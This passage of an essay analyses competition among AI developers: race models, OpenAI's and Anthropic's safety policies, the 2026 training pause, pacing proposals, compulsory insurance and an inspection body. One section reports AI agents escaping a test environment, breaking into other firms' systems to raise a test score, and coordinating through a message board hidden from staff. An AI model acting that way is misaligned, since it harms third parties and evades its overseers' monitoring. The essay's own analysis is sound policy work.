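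The models also differ on whether the threat of a worse catastrophe would make firms slow down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe is. If a rival will go ahead anyway, a firm faces the same loss whether it races or not, so only the prize affects its decision. Fudenberg and Koh find that enough danger makes all-out racing unstable, because a leading firm can lower the risk for a while by pausing. Their result better fits a leader whose rivals are far behind. A firm that is level with several others has less control over the danger, so a forecast of a worse catastrophe may do little to slow it.

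One firm's restraint could also persuade others to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect this to happen if the firm's commitment is believable. In Gan's model, a small step back by one lab slows its rivals only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each lab keeps whether it wins or loses, where N is the number of labs. For three labs, the prize must be more than three times that value. If the prize is smaller than the threshold, the rivals speed up. Gan's baseline is exactly at the threshold, so a small step back leaves the rivals' speed unchanged. A large one still makes them slow down, but only part of the way.

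Polborn (2025), an earlier paper by one of Bueno de Mesquita's co-authors, finds that once a race has at least two players, adding more makes it less reckless, plausibly because each player then has a smaller chance of winning but is just as exposed to a disaster. Competitive pressure can also fall as labs are added in Gan's model. If each new lab brings its own full danger instead of a share of a fixed total, the pressure is strongest with three labs and then weakens. The overall risk still rises in Gan's calculations for up to five labs, because more labs could cause a catastrophe. A merger that reduced five developers to four might therefore make the remaining ones either more or less careful, depending on which model is right.

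## How AI developers have acted under competition

AI developers openly say that their rivals' behaviour affects how careful they are willing to be, and OpenAI and Anthropic have written this into their safety policies. Yet both have added costly safeguards while rivals were close behind, and OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in 2026. Many of their employees now want the US government to help all developers slow down together if necessary.

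### Familiar incentives in a weaker form

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who worked at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that customers, liability law and regulation give AI firms reasons to make safe products, as they do other firms. But they thought all three incentives were weaker in AI, because risks can be hidden, harm can fall on third parties, and the damage can be too large for a firm to pay for. AI is also hard to regulate, they said, because regulators would need to understand the technology in detail and developers could move to countries with looser rules.

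Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. They also doubt that being first always helps a company, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research. Their argument applies only if the first developer gains at least a moderate advantage.

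In their analysis, all developers would be better off if everyone were careful, but each may expect to gain by cutting corners. Suppose a firm thinks there is a probability p that its rival will be careful. It does better by being careful too if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

where a, b, c and d are its payoffs in the four possible cases. Each term corresponds to a factor that makes cooperation more likely. The dollar figures are invented.

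| Factor | Meaning | Term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | The firm expects its rival to be careful | p | – |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both are careful | a | $10bn |
| Low exposure | Being the only careful firm costs little | b | $2bn |
| Low advantage | Being the only careless firm gains little | c | $12bn |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if both are careless | d | $4bn |

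With these payoffs, the firm earns $2bn more by being careless, whatever its rival does. If lawsuits and lost customers cut c to $9bn, the firm should be careful as long as it thinks p is above two-thirds. If b also rises to $3bn, the threshold falls to a half. Developers can therefore cooperate without trusting each other completely, but they need some way to limit what a careful firm loses to a careless one.

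### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. Its later Preparedness Framework sets out how it tests its models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards they need. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

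OpenAI set four conditions for any such adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

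The conditions prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards secretly, but the condition that the change not meaningfully increase overall risk is weaker than it seems. Suppose a rival's model creates a 1% yearly chance of a disaster and OpenAI's model adds 0.1%. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards and doubles the risk from its own model, the total rises from 1.1% to 1.2%. That increase might not seem meaningful, but if the disaster would do $1tn of damage, it costs the public an expected $1bn a year. The same increase also looks smaller by comparison when the rival is more reckless.

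Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had implied that the company would stop training or releasing more capable models if it could not make them acceptably safe. Version 3.0 dropped this pledge. It now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry, such as protecting models from theft by governments.

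Anthropic gave up a unilateral safety pledge in anticipation of a problem with careless rivals. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

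Competition was not the only reason. Anthropic (2026) found that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the federal government had made little progress on AI safety. Some of the stronger measures may also be impossible for any company acting alone. For example, a RAND report describes the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible". A company without competitors would also have faced unclear tests and unattainable security standards.

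The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI. They already thought a pause was unlikely. The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because this would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Japan's rules on reactor cracks had given TEPCO a similar reason to hide them.

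In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but thought it better to break them openly than silently. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will weaken theirs. They became more positive after studying the details, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. But they note that the company still largely evaluates its own work.

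Anthropic also made three commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All its competitors have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
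| A competitor has a better safeguard at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments covers a close race against careless rivals, which is the most dangerous case in many of the formal models. The policy says only that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases like this. The first two also require good evidence about rivals' unreleased models, which is hard to get while developers keep their work secret.

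### Testing time and the cost of monitoring

Developers do not seem to publish comparable figures for their total safety spending, so outsiders cannot check whether it has fallen as competition has grown. The evidence on testing time is better, though it comes from press reports. *The Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

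A race to be first would lead to shorter tests, but shorter tests don't necessarily mean less testing. OpenAI said that it was improving its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. A computer can run many tests in a day, and a small update may need fewer of them. Automation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for, which experts need time to find.

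On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into other companies' systems. The victims included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

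OpenAI did not monitor its agents closely enough. It focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which models could use tools. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's agents had worked together for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that employees did not know about.

OpenAI now monitors much more of this work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used for the activity it covers. A ten-week training run consisting entirely of such activity would take twelve weeks if the monitoring used the same chips. A two-week delay matters to a developer with a rival two months behind, so competition could explain why OpenAI had not monitored everything earlier, but overconfidence could explain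 it equally well. Some of the damage also fell on other companies, so the damage was partly an externality.

### When caution cost money

For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it intended to release. In August, its largest planned run was still on hold. Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. OpenAI also had early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which the Preparedness Framework required the company to pause until it had better safeguards.

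OpenAI's pause is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up time for safety without waiting for its rivals to do the same, but weaker evidence that one would accept a six-month delay. OpenAI said that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" but gave no total. Outside experts put the computing cost of investigating the break-in at $4m to $15m, excluding the value of the lost time. OpenAI also kept working on its customer products during the pause.

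Anthropic added stronger safeguards before any comparable accident had occurred. It introduced them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic says that its policy led it to develop the safeguards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first policy. Some other companies have since added classifiers against biological weapons.

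AI companies responded to one another's speed, but they also copied one another's precautions, much as the large DNA suppliers all kept expert review in 2009. However, Anthropic describes the cost of these precautions as reasonable, and it turned measures that would cost far more or need outside help into recommendations for the industry. This pattern suggests that voluntary standards can spread while they are fairly inexpensive but may fail when they threaten a company's position.

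Anthropic's dispute with the US military shows how a company can lose business to rivals by refusing a customer. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Nearly a thousand OpenAI and Google employees urged their companies to resist the military's pressure. The dispute was about how customers may use AI, not about preventing accidents, but a developer that refuses to sell an unsafe product could lose sales in the same way.

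Ordinary customers might reward careful developers, as they do in Tsoy's model, but there seems to be little public data on whether this happens in practice. Such customers would mainly be paying for fewer everyday mistakes, not for protection against a catastrophe.

### Proposals to slow every developer at once

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of AI developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day. OpenAI supported the letter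 as a company, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Signing was easy for the companies because the letter did not commit any of them to slow down. But what it asked for would matter, because in Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can restrain each other only if each finds out quickly when another speeds up. Today's developers have no reliable way to do that. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also called for tools to coordinate pacing "across labs and across countries".

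In September, Amodei published an essay that called for slower development and warned of a commercially driven race to the bottom. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test the models and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

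Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this wait, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That is about a sixth to a quarter of the delay Amodei would accept if the law required it of everyone. The gap may roughly indicate how much competition shortens a developer's delays, though Anthropic could have other reasons to start with a shorter one.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. One reason for suspicion is regulatory capture. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with the September essay about the race to the bottom but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, likewise wanted regulation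 but opposed leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The charge is more convincing for risk assessments and resident evaluators, which cost a small company about as much as a large one and so favour the large one. Anthropic accepts that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. The charge is less convincing for a waiting period for much stronger models, which would delay the leaders most and give the others time to catch up.

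OpenAI has a commercial interest in new rules too. Its *Pacing our model development* calls for California to strengthen SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI, by requiring developers to monitor models during training. OpenAI already pays for such monitoring, so it has the same motive as the DNA suppliers that asked for a screening law, though the public could still benefit.

Developers could also agree on safety among themselves, but antitrust law limits what they can agree to. Askell and colleagues stress that firms can cooperate on safety while still competing on research. Agreeing to test for the same dangers fits that description, but agreeing to delay releases is closer to the collusion that the law forbids, since customers would have to wait for better products. It would be safer for a government to set any common delay.

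### Compulsory insurance

Some researchers want to use institutions from nuclear power to govern AI. Trout (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 2025) examines when requiring AI developers to buy insurance would reduce harm. Insurance can easily increase harm, because a firm has less reason to be careful when somebody else pays for its accidents. It reduces harm only if the insurer does enough to prevent losses, for example by inspecting the firm, charging it more for risky behaviour or refusing to cover it.

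Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks the policy would work best under these conditions:

- It covers catastrophes and leaves out routine product failures, which customers and ordinary liability already discourage.
- One specialised insurer covers all the major developers, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own together.
- The law forbids a developer to use a "pure captive", an insurer that it owns itself, because it would then be insuring itself.

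One reason to have a single insurer is that competition can also lead insurers to neglect risk. Some have charged risky customers too little to win market share, and a developer could look for whichever insurer asked the fewest questions. Trout expects that the right kind of insurer will not appear unless the government requires developers to buy this cover.

The premiums would also have to depend on each AI developer's own precautions, unlike the equal payments that reactor owners make under the Price-Anderson Act. Texas insurers could judge an oil driller on its record, but no AI developer has a long record of catastrophes, so insurers would have to rely on inspections and expert opinion, at least at first.

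Even a well-informed insurer may have too little at stake to demand a worthwhile safeguard. Suppose that a $1tn disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, a safeguard would halve that chance, and the policy pays at most $10bn. The safeguard is worth $500m a year to society but only $5m a year to the insurer. If it cost more than $5m a year, the insurer would have no financial reason to demand it. Insurance could therefore do a lot to prevent a $10bn accident but much less to prevent the worst disasters.

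### An inspection body for AI

The other nuclear model is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which American utilities inspect one another's reactors. Askell and colleagues contrast it with Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme in the US chemicals industry that is generally considered less successful. They suggest that INPO did better because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could monitor the programme and punish offenders. An AI equivalent would probably need similar support, which could come from the government power to block risky training that Amodei proposes.

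Developers would also need to believe that one company's accident would hurt them all. Trout thinks an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation. But a business can often switch to another developer's model, whereas a reactor owner's customers can't simply switch to another reactor when one fails. Rivals might therefore gain from an AI accident unless governments responded by restricting all developers.

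AI developers, like oil companies, would worry about showing trade secrets to inspectors on loan from rivals. An AI inspection body would therefore do better to hire permanent staff and restrict what information they could share.

Finally, the body would have to include nearly every company able to build a dangerous model. RAND concludes that governance like that of nuclear technology may suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical equipment that governments can monitor. If dangerous models became cheap to make and the body inspected only a few large developers, customers could go to other developers, just as they can buy DNA from companies outside the consortium.
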